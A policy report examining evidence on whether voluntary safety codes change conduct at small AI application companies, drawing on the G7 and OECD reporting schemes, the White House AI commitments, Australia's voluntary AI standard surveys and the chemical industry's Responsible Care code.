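# Do voluntary safety codes change behaviour at smaller AI deployers?

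## What a voluntary code asks of a small AI company, and how to tell whether it works

A voluntary code is a published set of safety practices that companies are not legally required to adopt. Chemical makers have had one, Responsible Care, since the 1980s, and Australia's government has issued one for AI. In 2023 the G7 agreed a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Many more companies build products on models that others trained, and governments have begun asking these companies, including very small ones, to follow codes too. It is unclear whether codes change what these companies do.

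A hypothetical company with ten staff sells online shops a chatbot, under its own brand, that answers shoppers' questions about orders and refunds. It pays a model provider, a company that trains an AI model and sells access to it, and adds its own instructions, the shops' product data and a chat window. It has never trained a model itself. This report calls such a business an application company, meaning one that sells a product that runs on another company's model.

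A typical code would ask this company to name a responsible person, assess the risks before launch, test the product, keep a human able to step in, monitor the chatbot in use and give people a way to complain. The G7's *Toolkit for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises (SMEs) Deploying Artificial Intelligence (AI)* covers businesses of this size, those with fewer than 250 employees. It advises them to consider what could go wrong in the task, and whether an AI tool suits it at all, before they start using a system. Where the risk is higher, they should buy from a trusted supplier that has already tested the system. The G7's example of monitoring is a customer-service chatbot. The business should watch the replies, and may need the developer's help to fix the bot if it keeps giving wrong information or users can steer it to other purposes.

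The toolkit covers the rest of the list less thoroughly. It contains no request for a named responsible person, only an annexed principle about "accountability and governance processes". The G7 recommends a classification scheme that can help a firm work out how much human oversight a chatbot needs. The request on complaints is very weak, since organisations are only "encouraged to consider" making it easier for users to report problems.

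The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, collects companies' reports on how they follow the G7 code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* requires companies to state who has the authority to deploy a system, who is ultimately accountable for risk decisions, and whether they have a channel for incident reports. But a company can answer many of these questions by ticking "No".

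For the ten-person company, this might mean a founder who takes responsibility, a week spent trying to make the bot promise refunds that no shop offers, a rule that a human takes over disputed charges, a weekly reading of sample conversations, and a complaints button with a person assigned to respond. These are ordinary measures, but they take time from people who have other jobs.

### Who counts as a deployer

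From here on, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work or offers one to customers, whoever trained the model. The chatbot company is a deployer, and so is each shop that buys from it. The G7 uses roughly this definition. The OECD now separates application developers from deployers, which would make the chatbot company an application developer and the shops deployers.

European law defines these roles in another way. In *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's website, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that offers a chatbot under its own name is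 a provider, and so is an organisation that builds one in-house for its own use. The invented company would therefore be a provider in the EU, even though the model inside its product came from elsewhere.

Since 2 August 2026 the Act has required such providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. If the company adds that notice for its European users, the change cannot be attributed to a voluntary code.

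### Why small companies are a harder case

Journalists, researchers and regulators watch large model providers, so somebody may well notice if one breaks a pledge. Few people other than its customers have heard of a ten-person chatbot firm, so it has less of a reputation to protect and fewer people watching it.

Compliance work also does not shrink with the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proper risk assessment takes 80 hours at any firm. At 1,800 working hours per person per year, that is about 0.4% of a ten-person firm's annual labour and 0.004% of a thousand-person firm's. *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms, 2026) examined more than 8,500 answers that American small businesses gave in late 2024, and found that shortages of time, staff capacity and know-how were among the barriers to using AI at all.

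The chatbot company also cannot inspect the model's training data or rerun the provider's safety tests. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes how companies further down the chain depend on what the model provider tells them, which can leave gaps. Some small businesses did not choose their AI. One respondent to the American survey complained that its bookkeeping software had added AI features that the user could not switch off.

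The last difference is sheer number. Small and medium-sized firms make up over 99% of companies in OECD economies, and nearly 40% of the American respondents were using AI or planning to. Most of them would not be selling chatbots, but the arithmetic of checking is still unkind. Say an inspector needs five days per company and works 220 days a year. Ten model providers would take 50 days. Ten thousand application companies would take 50,000 days, or about 227 inspectors working for a year. A team of ten could visit 440 of the companies annually, which is 4.4%. (These numbers are invented too.)

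Few small firms have so far reported on the G7 code. Of the first 24 reports, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, counted 18 from organisations with at least 250 employees, three from medium-sized ones and three from organisations with fewer than ten people. None came from organisations with 10 to 49 employees, the group that would include the chatbot company. The OECD (2026) relaunched the scheme in May 2026 with a simpler form meant for smaller firms, and more than 50 organisations pledged to report. Several were start-ups, and others, such as Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, had reported in the first round.

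### How a code can fail

A voluntary code may suffer from adverse selection, where the companies with the worst practices have the most reason to join because membership hides them among better ones. A shop choosing between two chatbots cannot see how carefully either company tests. If both companies have the code's badge, the shop will treat each as an average member, overrating the careless one and underrating the careful one. Without entry checks, both can get the badge by filling in a form. As more careless companies join, the badge becomes a weaker sign of careful testing, and careful companies lose interest in it. Entry checks can reverse this by requiring more work from companies with more to fix.

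Free-riding can also make a code fail, even when every company starts out equally good. A free-rider benefits from the better reputation or lighter regulation that a code brings without paying to follow it. Suppose each of a thousand application companies would save $60,000 if the industry behaved well enough to head off a new law, and good behaviour costs each of them $40,000. If all comply and the law is avoided, each comes out $20,000 ahead. But if one company's compliance raises the chance of avoiding the law by only 0.1 percentage points, it spends $40,000 for an expected benefit of $60. Each company therefore has reason to leave the effort to the others. With ten big companies instead of a thousand small ones, each company's compliance would affect the outcome more, and shirking would be easier to detect.

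Symbolic adoption means that a company takes on a code's documents, committees or badge without changing how it operates. Documents take little effort to produce and outsiders can see them, whereas reading chatbot transcripts every week is tedious and nobody outside would know if it stopped. This can happen without fraud, as when a founder downloads a policy template, fully intends to follow it, and then gets busy.

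The G7 scheme rests on self-attestation, meaning that a company states that it complies and nobody outside checks whether it does. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff verify that the company comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that the links work. They do not assess the substance of the answers, and a listing is not a certificate. Bogen and colleagues found that in the first round most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from planned or pilot ones, and few gave figures such as error rates. Some smaller developers mixed real content with promotion. Part of the vagueness came from the form, which often asked whether a company did something without asking how. Readers cannot tell from the reports which companies had changed their conduct and which had only described it.

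### What codes might do anyway

Some companies skip safeguards because they have never thought of them. Participants in the workshop behind the G7 toolkit said they often lacked the in-house expertise to turn general principles into practice. A company like that may benefit more from a short list of things to try before launch than from any threat. Codes can also spread norms. Once most chatbot companies keep an incident log, a new employee from a competitor will expect to find one.

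Customers can also push companies to follow a code. A large retailer may ask a chatbot supplier how it handles errors, and a supplier that has worked through a code will have an answer ready. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large deployers should count meaningful reports in a company's favour when they buy. They also conclude that reporting can help a company find gaps and sort out who is responsible for what. Their evidence comes from the reports, interviews and 110 survey responses. Researchers were the largest group among respondents who gave an affiliation. This is decent evidence that people find reporting useful, but weaker evidence about how chatbots behave afterwards.

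### Improvement is not enough

A fall in members' incident rates does not by itself show that a code works, because comparable companies that never joined may have improved just as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members had 10 serious incidents per million conversations before they joined and 8 a year later, while comparable non-members went from 10 to 7.

| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
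|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Comparable non-members | 10 | 7 | −3 |

Members improved, but there is no sign that the code helped. If anything, they did slightly worse than they would have done outside it. AI companies can easily improve without a code's help, because when a model provider releases a better model, every chatbot that runs on it makes fewer mistakes, whether or not its owner has signed the code.

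The code's treatment effect is the change in behaviour it causes. A selection effect is a difference between members and non-members that the code did not cause. If members had 6 incidents both before and after the code, and non-members had 10 both times, a survey taken afterwards would show members with 40% fewer incidents. All of that gap would be selection, because the companies that joined were already more careful.

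Comparing how the two groups change over time deals with a fixed gap of this kind, but it assumes that, without the code, members would have changed as non-members did. Companies that were about to improve anyway may be the ones that join, which makes the code look more effective than it is. A code that requires members to monitor their chatbots may also reveal incidents that nobody counted before, which makes it look less effective. The cleanest test would be to offer a code to randomly chosen companies and compare them with the rest. There seems to be no such study of small AI deployers, or even a good comparison of members with non-members, so any prediction about these companies is an inference from other cases.

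### When a safeguard pays

The incentive at work can be written in one line. Let *c* be the cost of a safeguard and *b* the private benefit it brings the company, such as fewer angry customers. Let *p* be the chance of being caught without the safeguard and *L* the loss if that happens. A company that installs the safeguard ends up with *b* − *c*. A company that skips it expects to lose *pL*. So a company that cares only about money, and is neutral about risk, installs it when

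*c* < *b* + *pL*.

Suppose the chatbot company's safeguards cost $40,000 a year and bring it no private benefit, and being caught without them would cost it $500,000. (These numbers are invented.) At a 1% chance of being caught, the expected loss is $5,000 and the company skips the safeguards, while at 10% the expected loss is $50,000 and it installs them. The break-even point is 8%. The ten inspectors from earlier reach only 4.4% of companies a year, so even if they never missed anything, it would take just over 18 of them to reach 8%.

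A company's size also matters. A company worth $200,000 would go bankrupt before it lost $500,000, so its expected loss at a 10% chance of being caught is only $20,000, and it skips the safeguards that a richer company would install. Customer demand and teaching can make safeguards more worthwhile. A customer who will pay $20,000 more for a chatbot with proper safeguards raises *b* and halves the original tipping point to 4%, and a good free template lowers *c*.

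Signing the code is a separate decision from paying for the safeguards, and it costs much less. The OECD estimates that its report takes three to four hours to complete. At an invented rate of $100 an hour, that is at most $400, or 1% of the cost of the safeguards. The company gets the badge for that $400 whether or not it spends the $40,000 on safeguards, so the badge's value does not belong in *b*. It counts only if the company can lose the badge, and then it is part of *L*. The OECD can remove a company whose actions don't match its report, but OECD staff do not check the substance of reports, so *p* depends on somebody else discovering the mismatch.

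## Two AI codes that have been measured: the White House pledges and Australia's voluntary standard

Researchers have tried to measure what companies did under two AI codes. The first was a set of promises that 16 prominent AI companies made to the White House. The second was a standard that Australia's government wrote for every organisation in the country that develops or uses AI. Neither study covered firms like the ten-person chatbot company. The White House signatories include some of the largest companies in the world, and the main Australian survey left out firms with fewer than 20 staff. Still, this evidence is fairly direct because it concerns AI codes, while most of the later cases come from other industries.

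### Sixteen companies and eight promises

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Eight more (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, or attack them to find weaknesses, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments were to mark AI-made audio and images, publish what models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and use AI to work on problems such as climate change.

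The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these promises, and there was no penalty for breaking them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked independently in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company includes its AI systems in its bug bounty programme (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws). A company earned a point for an indicator if, by the end of 2024, it had itself published enough evidence of meeting it. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

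Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from ambiguous wording in the promises. For example, the companies had committed to "protecting children", which might mean blocking abusive images or keeping young children off chatbots.

The average score was about 52%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Every company had published what its models could do, which is hardly surprising, since companies with something to sell do that anyway. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. On guarding model weights the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored nothing. (The paper is inconsistent about Palantir, which gets no marks for this in the text and full marks in the table. With full marks the average would be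 23%.)

### Why the later signers scored lower

The July 2023 signers averaged 69% and the September signers 45%. The table breaks these averages down by commitment, using the scores Wang and colleagues gave each company, and leaves out Apple.

| Commitment | July 2023 signers (7) | September 2023 signers (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 100% | 97% |
| Public reporting | 76% | 61% |
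| Sharing information on risks | 75% | 38% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 71% | 6% |
| Research on risks to society | 71% | 41% |
| Red-teaming | 57% | 21% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 43% | 33% |
| Guarding model weights | 38% | 0% or 13% |
| All 30 indicators | 69% | 45% |

Timing is a poor explanation for the gap. The July group signed two months before the September group, and both had more than 15 months before the scoring. Inflection signed on the same day as OpenAI and scored 37%, level with the weakest September signers. Timing is a better explanation for Apple's low score, because Apple signed only about five months before the cut-off.

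Company size does not explain much either. Anthropic and OpenAI employ a small fraction of the staff of Apple or IBM, and far outscored both. But being a start-up was no advantage, because Inflection, Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI all scored between 37% and 43%. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. They averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes technical reports meant partly to help companies keep such commitments. But it is at least as likely that the Forum attracted companies that were already doing this work. Four of the six founded it in the same month that they signed the pledges.

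A third possibility is that the commitments suited some companies badly. A company that mostly uses other people's models has few weights to protect, but scores zero for not protecting them. The mismatch can also raise a score, as when a company that makes no audio or images got a full score for marking them properly. As a rough correction, leaving out both commitments gives the July signers an average of 68% and the September signers 40%, which widens the gap from 24 points to 28.

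The row on rewarding outsiders is the hardest to explain by a bad fit, because any software company can pay people who find flaws in its AI products. Seven of the eight September signers scored zero in that row. Salesforce ran a bounty programme but had not said that it covered AI systems. A bad fit probably explains some of the difference in other rows. Red-teaming was supposed to cover biological and chemical weapons, which is an odd requirement for a company like Adobe. The July text also applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company that never reached that level could argue that it had promised nothing. In September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best.

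Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already matched the commitments better. That would be a selection effect, and their data fit it well, but they can't confirm it because they have no scores from before the pledges or for companies that never signed. Their automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn points for work it finished before signing. The 52% score therefore doesn't show how much the pledges changed, since the same companies might have scored 30% without them or might have scored 52% anyway.

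### What companies do not publish

Scores based on what companies publish can overstate or understate what they do. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged the companies to publish anything. A company may guard its model weights very well without disclosing how, and that secrecy is arguably good security. The 17% therefore measures what companies disclosed, and their actual security could be much better.

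The companies' conduct could also be worse than the documents suggest, because the researchers could not inspect it. They gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something that undermined the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

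A ten-person application company would do badly in an exercise like this however it behaved, because it has no policy team to write transparency reports. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit a company's place in the supply chain and let the public verify companies' actions. They commend Anthropic for a web page that lists each commitment beside the actions it has taken, but note that such a page doesn't prove the actions were sufficient. A small company could write a page like that in an afternoon, but someone would then have to read thousands of them.

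### Australia's standard and the survey that followed it

In Australia, researchers asked the companies directly. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), published on 5 September 2024, sets out ten "guardrails" for organisations throughout the AI supply chain. These cover the same topics as the typical code for the chatbot company, and add data protection, supply chains, record-keeping, consultation and telling people when they are dealing with AI.

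Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) is the main attempt to measure whether organisations do these things. The National AI Centre, the government body that promotes the guidance, sponsored the work. In April and early May 2025, Fifth Quadrant, a research company, surveyed 418 people with a large say in AI strategy at organisations with 20 or more staff that were using or introducing AI. It asked them about 45 practices and turned the answers into a score out of 100.

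The average was 43, one point lower than the year before. Organisations with 20 to 99 staff scored 40, and those with 1,000 or more scored 47.

About a third of respondents said their organisation had the Voluntary AI Safety Standard in place, and 94% had some AI standard or guideline, counting in-house rules and the international management-system standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Fifth Quadrant classed the weakest 17% of organisations as "Emerging". In that group, 81% said they had standards or guidelines, but on average they had carried out only four or five of the 45 practices.

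This looks a lot like symbolic adoption. The 27% of the group that were still introducing AI may reasonably have written their rules before starting to use it. The rest were already using AI, so this can't explain most of the cases.

### Points for plans

The Index score can overstate how much an organisation has done. Fifth Quadrant gave two points for each practice an organisation had carried out and one point for each it only planned, then weighted the five parts of the Index equally. An organisation that planned all 45 practices but had carried out none would score 50, which is above the national average and enough to place it in "Implementing", the second-highest of the four groups.

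The figures for the four groups imply that a typical organisation had carried out about 14 of the 45 practices, or 32%. Roughly 11 of the 43 points in the real average therefore come from plans not yet carried out. Even the 32% is self-reported, often by people describing their own work.

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024), based on 413 decision makers, gives a rough picture of conduct before the standard, which it called "forthcoming". It covered 38 practices, and Fifth Quadrant changed the list for 2025 to match the guardrails, so the two headline scores do not measure quite the same thing. The share of practices carried out is easier to compare. In 2024 organisations had carried out 12 of the 38 on average, which is also 32%.

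Some questions stayed nearly the same in both years:

| Practice carried out | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full documentation of AI development | 49% | 49% |
| Telling staff, customers and others about the use of AI | 46% | 41% |
| Specific oversight and control measures | 23% | 23% |
| Checking vendors' claims about performance | 18% | 21% |

The sample also shifted slightly towards small organisations. Those with 20 to 99 staff made up 18% of the sample in Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Full Report* (2024) and 23% a year later. Small organisations score lower, so this shift pulled the average down, but only by about 0.2 points. With about 400 responses each year and such widely spread scores, chance alone could easily produce a one-point drop.

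So not much changed in the first seven or eight months after the standard came out, but this doesn't show that the standard had no effect. Seven months is a short time to reorganise anything, and the share of respondents that were new to AI had grown since 2024. Organisations that had used AI for less than four years scored 42, while those with more experience scored 54, so the additional beginners could have hidden an improvement among everyone else. A control group would help settle this, but the government published the standard for the whole country at once, so there were no similar Australian organisations without it to compare.

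### What the gap between large and small firms means

Part of the seven-point gap between the smallest and largest organisations in the survey reflects inexperience rather than neglect of safety. Only 12% of AI users with 20 to 99 staff had four or more years of practice with AI, compared with 35% of those with at least 1,000 staff. If that experience adds 12 points at any size, this difference alone would account for nearly three of the seven points.

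Some of the gap may also come from the list of practices, which includes setting up an AI risk committee and hiring outside consultants to review systems for bias. These make little sense as priorities for a firm with 25 staff, and Fifth Quadrant suggests that some practices may be more relevant to larger organisations. The gap is modest in absolute terms. The smaller firms had carried out 13 practices on average and the largest 16. The smaller firms also did about as well as the whole sample at giving people a way to intervene in critical AI decisions (39% against 37%), a safeguard that would matter a good deal for a chatbot handling refunds.

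We can't learn much from this about the standard's effect on small firms, and it doesn't show that they do well, since 13 practices out of 45 is not many. But the survey gives little reason to think that companies with fewer than a hundred employees are far less careful than larger ones.

### Confidence and control

Many organisations rated their safeguards more highly than their answers about particular practices justified. Fifth Quadrant asked how well they ensured that people could control an AI system or step in when it went wrong, and 58% gave themselves at least 8 out of 10. Only 23% had specific oversight measures for AI that learns or acts on its own.

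Fifth Quadrant presents this as a gap of 35 points, which is a bit harsh, because many companies use AI that does neither and don't need such measures. A fairer comparison is with the 37% who had given people a way to intervene. That still leaves a gap of 21 points between what organisations believed about themselves and what they said they had done.

The figures on bought-in AI are worse, and more relevant to application companies. Two-thirds of the organisations (67%) used AI systems from outside vendors, but only 21% had assessed a vendor's claims about performance. Even if all the organisations that checked were vendor customers, fewer than a third of customers had done so. Among the "Leading" organisations, the best group in the Index, only half had. The chatbot company can't inspect its provider's training data, but it can test the model on a few hundred difficult refund requests before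 relying on the provider's claims.

Another set of results suggests less overconfidence. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports on nearly 250 organisations that filled in an online version of the 2025 Index themselves. Their average score was 44, almost the same as in the 2025 survey, but they rated their ability to use AI responsibly at only 5.9 out of 10. Respondents to the survey had rated their capability to design and build responsible AI at 7.4. Fifth Quadrant concluded that the organisations in the online group were "not overstating their progress".

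The self-assessment and the panel survey had different questions and different respondents. People who seek out a self-assessment probably suspect a problem, while panel members answer whatever questionnaire they are sent. This evidence is not enough to judge whether Australian companies in general are overconfident.

Fifth Quadrant also treats the two similar averages as a sign that 44 is a fair reading for the whole country, but the scores were spread rather differently in the two samples. In the self-assessment, 31% of organisations fell into the lowest group and 21% into the highest, compared with 17% and 12% in the survey.

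Among the self-assessed organisations, 53% had engaged their leadership on responsible AI and 45% had a risk or governance committee. Only 20% had robust processes for noticing when a system in use had started to go wrong, 21% offered a remedy to members of the public whom it harmed, and 17% had oversight measures for AI that learns or acts on its own. Committees cost less than monitoring and are easier to show to outsiders, so symbolic adoption would produce roughly this pattern. An honest effort that was only half finished would too, because a company has to decide who is responsible before anyone can do the work. A quarter of the organisations said they planned to add oversight for autonomous systems, and 34% planned to monitor for drift. A later survey of the same organisations could show which of them had done so.

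### Firms with fewer than 20 staff

Another survey, the SME AI Pulse, includes businesses with no more than four employees. Fifth Quadrant runs it every month for the National AI Centre and weights the answers from its 400 or so respondents to match the national mix of businesses. *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) reports that about 43% of small and medium-sized businesses were using AI to some extent between December 2025 and February 2026. The most common safeguard was checking the AI's output before it affected customers, which about half of those users did. Far fewer were open with customers about their use of AI or had a formal way for customers to raise concerns.

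Even the half may be too high, because the survey counted plans as well as current practice. The National AI Centre's *How we collect data on AI adoption* reproduces the questions, and the relevant option reads "We/We will check AI results before they affect customers/clients." A business that meant to start checking next year could truthfully tick it. The other options also combine plans with current practice.

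Checking output before it reaches a customer also suits some uses of AI much better than others. A shop owner can check a newsletter drafted by a model, and content generation is one of the two most common uses in the Pulse. But this kind of checking doesn't work for a chatbot that answers shoppers within seconds. A company selling one has to test it beforehand, monitor it in use and give people a way to complain, which is one of the things small businesses tend to lack.

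Written policies seem to be rarer still among small firms. *Getting the foundations right for responsible AI in small businesses* (Vido, 2026) cites a survey by MYOB, the software company where Vido leads work on AI safety, in which 85% of small and medium-sized businesses had no formal policy on AI use. Many of these businesses presumably do not use AI. If the Pulse's figure of 43% is right for the share of such businesses that use it, and all the businesses with a policy are among them, then about a third of the users have a policy. In the 2025 Index, 94% of organisations with 20 or more staff claimed to have some kind of standard or guideline. The two surveys are not directly comparable, because a loose guideline is easier to claim than a formal policy, but the difference is large enough that applying the Index's results to a ten-person firm is risky.

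The Pulse does not isolate the effect of the government's guidance. Its closest question is whether a business is, or will be, "committed to following best practice guidelines", and a business could answer yes without having heard of the standard.

### A standard that lasted thirteen months

On 21 October 2025 the government replaced the standard with the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), which has six essential practices instead of the standard's ten guardrails. The guidance comes in a basic version for organisations just starting with AI and a more technical version. It also includes templates for an AI policy and a register of AI tools. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, industry had asked for advice that was clearer, simpler and easier to act on.

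This was probably good for small companies that have nobody to write a policy, though a template doesn't change their chance of being caught without safeguards. The replacement also cut short the only before-and-after comparison, because the 2025 Index is the only full survey taken while the standard was in force and later measurements of conduct will use a different list.

The law firm White & Case, in *Australia launches new AI guidance*, called the replacement of the voluntary standard after only 12 months "somewhat surprising" and thought it cast doubt on the mandatory guardrails the government had proposed earlier. If companies had been treating the standard as practice for a coming law, that doubt gave them one less reason to follow it. The surveys do not show how many companies saw it that way.

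The government has since moved towards legislation, though mostly for companies other than small deployers. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* describes a speech by the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on 15 July 2026 as a significant shift away from relying on voluntary instruments. The Australian Labor Party's *AI in Australia's interests* sets out the plan to legislate standards for large data centres and AI training early in 2027. A ten-person company that rents a model and sells a chatbot neither runs a large data centre nor trains AI, so it would probably still rely on voluntary guidance and existing general law for its own safety practices.

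## Chemical makers and distributors: codes with and without expulsion

The American chemical industry offers a better test than the Australian surveys, which had no comparison group. Only a minority of its companies belonged to the association behind Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary code, but both members and non-members had to report their toxic emissions to the government every year. Several teams have used those reports to compare the two groups.

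### How Responsible Care began

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster also hurt chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* cites polls in which the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

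In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Companies could avoid the code by not joining, but the roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output. Members committed to ten principles and more than 100 management practices, which covered pollution, worker safety, emergencies, transport, and relations with neighbours and customers.

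Members had to organise certain activities, but they set their own targets. For example, they had to pursue an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but no rule specified how large the reduction should be. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

The code also began as pure self-attestation. Each member assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a form signed by its chief executive, which no outsider checked. The association's stated policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had expelled none when King and Lenox wrote, about ten years after the code began. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for the lack of expulsions, since it limits how far competitors may punish each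 other.

### Who joined, and who improved

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Membership grew from 130 of these firms in 1990 to 160 by 1996. The members were large firms and owned about a third of the plants.

Adding up pounds of emissions would have treated a food colouring like a nerve poison, so the researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity. A plant's emissions in a year were

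*E* = Σ *w* × *e*,

where *e* is the number of pounds of a chemical that the plant released and *w* is the chemical's weight. The weight is one divided by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report under American law. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than predicted was dirty for its kind.

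Firms with dirty plants were more likely to be members, and so were firms in the more polluting branches of the industry. Members also tended to be bigger, better known and more dependent on chemicals. Adverse selection would produce a membership like this, but there are other possible explanations. Dirty firms had the most to learn from other companies' methods, and members may have measured their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox also found no surge of dirty firms joining the code or clean firms leaving it after 1990, so the membership did not deteriorate over time.

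Over the whole period the industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a typical member could truthfully have reported great progress. But in the company-level estimates, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the code began, while members' rose by only about 2.

King and Lenox also compared the two groups' emissions relative to similar plants from 1990 to 1996, and members again improved more slowly. But the gap was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between companies. That version of the test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it can easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox were fairly confident that the code had not sped up members' improvement, and much less confident that it had slowed it.

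### Correcting for the choice to join

Selection could still explain these results. If firms that found pollution hard to cut joined to get help or to deflect criticism, they would have lagged behind with or without the code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* addresses this problem with instrumental variables. An instrument here is something that changes how likely a company is to join but affects a plant's pollution only through membership.

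They give the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Responsible Care becomes cheaper to join, because Dow has to pay for that cleanup anyway. Companies join as a whole, so Dow's plant in Louisiana would come under the code too. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to change anything in Louisiana. The Louisiana plant's membership is then partly an accident of what happened elsewhere, which is close to random assignment in a trial.

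In an invented example, plants whose sister plants face such pressure are 20 percentage points more likely to be under the code, and emit 3% more, than otherwise similar plants. If the pressure affects emissions only through membership, the 20 extra members in every 100 plants account for the whole 3%, so membership raises a plant's emissions by 3% ÷ 0.2, or 15%.

Single-plant companies have no sister plants, so for them the researchers used three other instruments: whether the firm belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, whether it was a member the previous year, and how many other plants in its branch were under the code.

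Before the correction, members' plants emitted roughly 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than other plants with similar characteristics. After it, the gap shrank to 3–5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the raw difference was therefore a selection effect. The 95% range for the effect of membership ran from a 2% reduction in emissions to a 12% increase, so even the most favourable estimate in that range was a small improvement.

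That was an earlier version of the study. The version the two economists published in 2013 used a larger sample, 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, and found a worse effect. Plants owned by members raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of that decline.

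This design is stronger than King and Lenox's because it deals directly with the decision to join and doesn't depend on a few firms that changed status. It also covers five more years and uses better data on plant size. King and Lenox filled gaps in their employment figures with unreliable, self-reported production ratios. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

The instruments could still be invalid. If Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and then installs it in Louisiana, events at one plant do affect pollution at the other, and the estimate confuses the effect of the process with the effect of the code. Companies that belonged to the trade association in 1988 may also have differed from the rest in ways that affected their later emissions. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests for invalid instruments and found no sign of a problem, but such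 tests can't prove that the instruments are valid.

Another reason for caution is that the two versions of the study differ. The published version found that pollution relative to plant size rose by 15.1%, which is outside the range given in the earlier one. The estimated size of the harm evidently depends a good deal on the sample and the model. A third problem affects every comparison with non-members. If the code also led non-members to clean up, by spreading better methods or drawing attention to companies outside it, the comparison makes the code look worse than it was.

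However, none of these estimates shows an average reduction in pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that regulators may have watched members less closely, or that companies may have treated joining as a substitute for cleaning up. In the earlier version, they found a significant improvement at only about 1% of members' plants. The effect did not vary significantly with plant or firm size.

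### A better record on accidents

The findings on safety are more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a cut of 69%. These accidents were serious, since companies had to report one if it killed someone or put at least three people in hospital (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*).

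The 69% is probably too high. When the researchers matched members' plants with similar plants outside the code, they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger estimate implies about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants without the code, so 0.66 is a cut of about 15%. The larger estimate also assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution affects accidents only by making companies join, which is doubtful, since a company that replaces a dirty process may get a safer one. Matching, however, can't account for differences between companies that nobody measured.

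Even 15% would be a real achievement for a code with no outside checks, but it may have been temporary. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant difference between members and non-members. They suggest that the benefit went to early joiners, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

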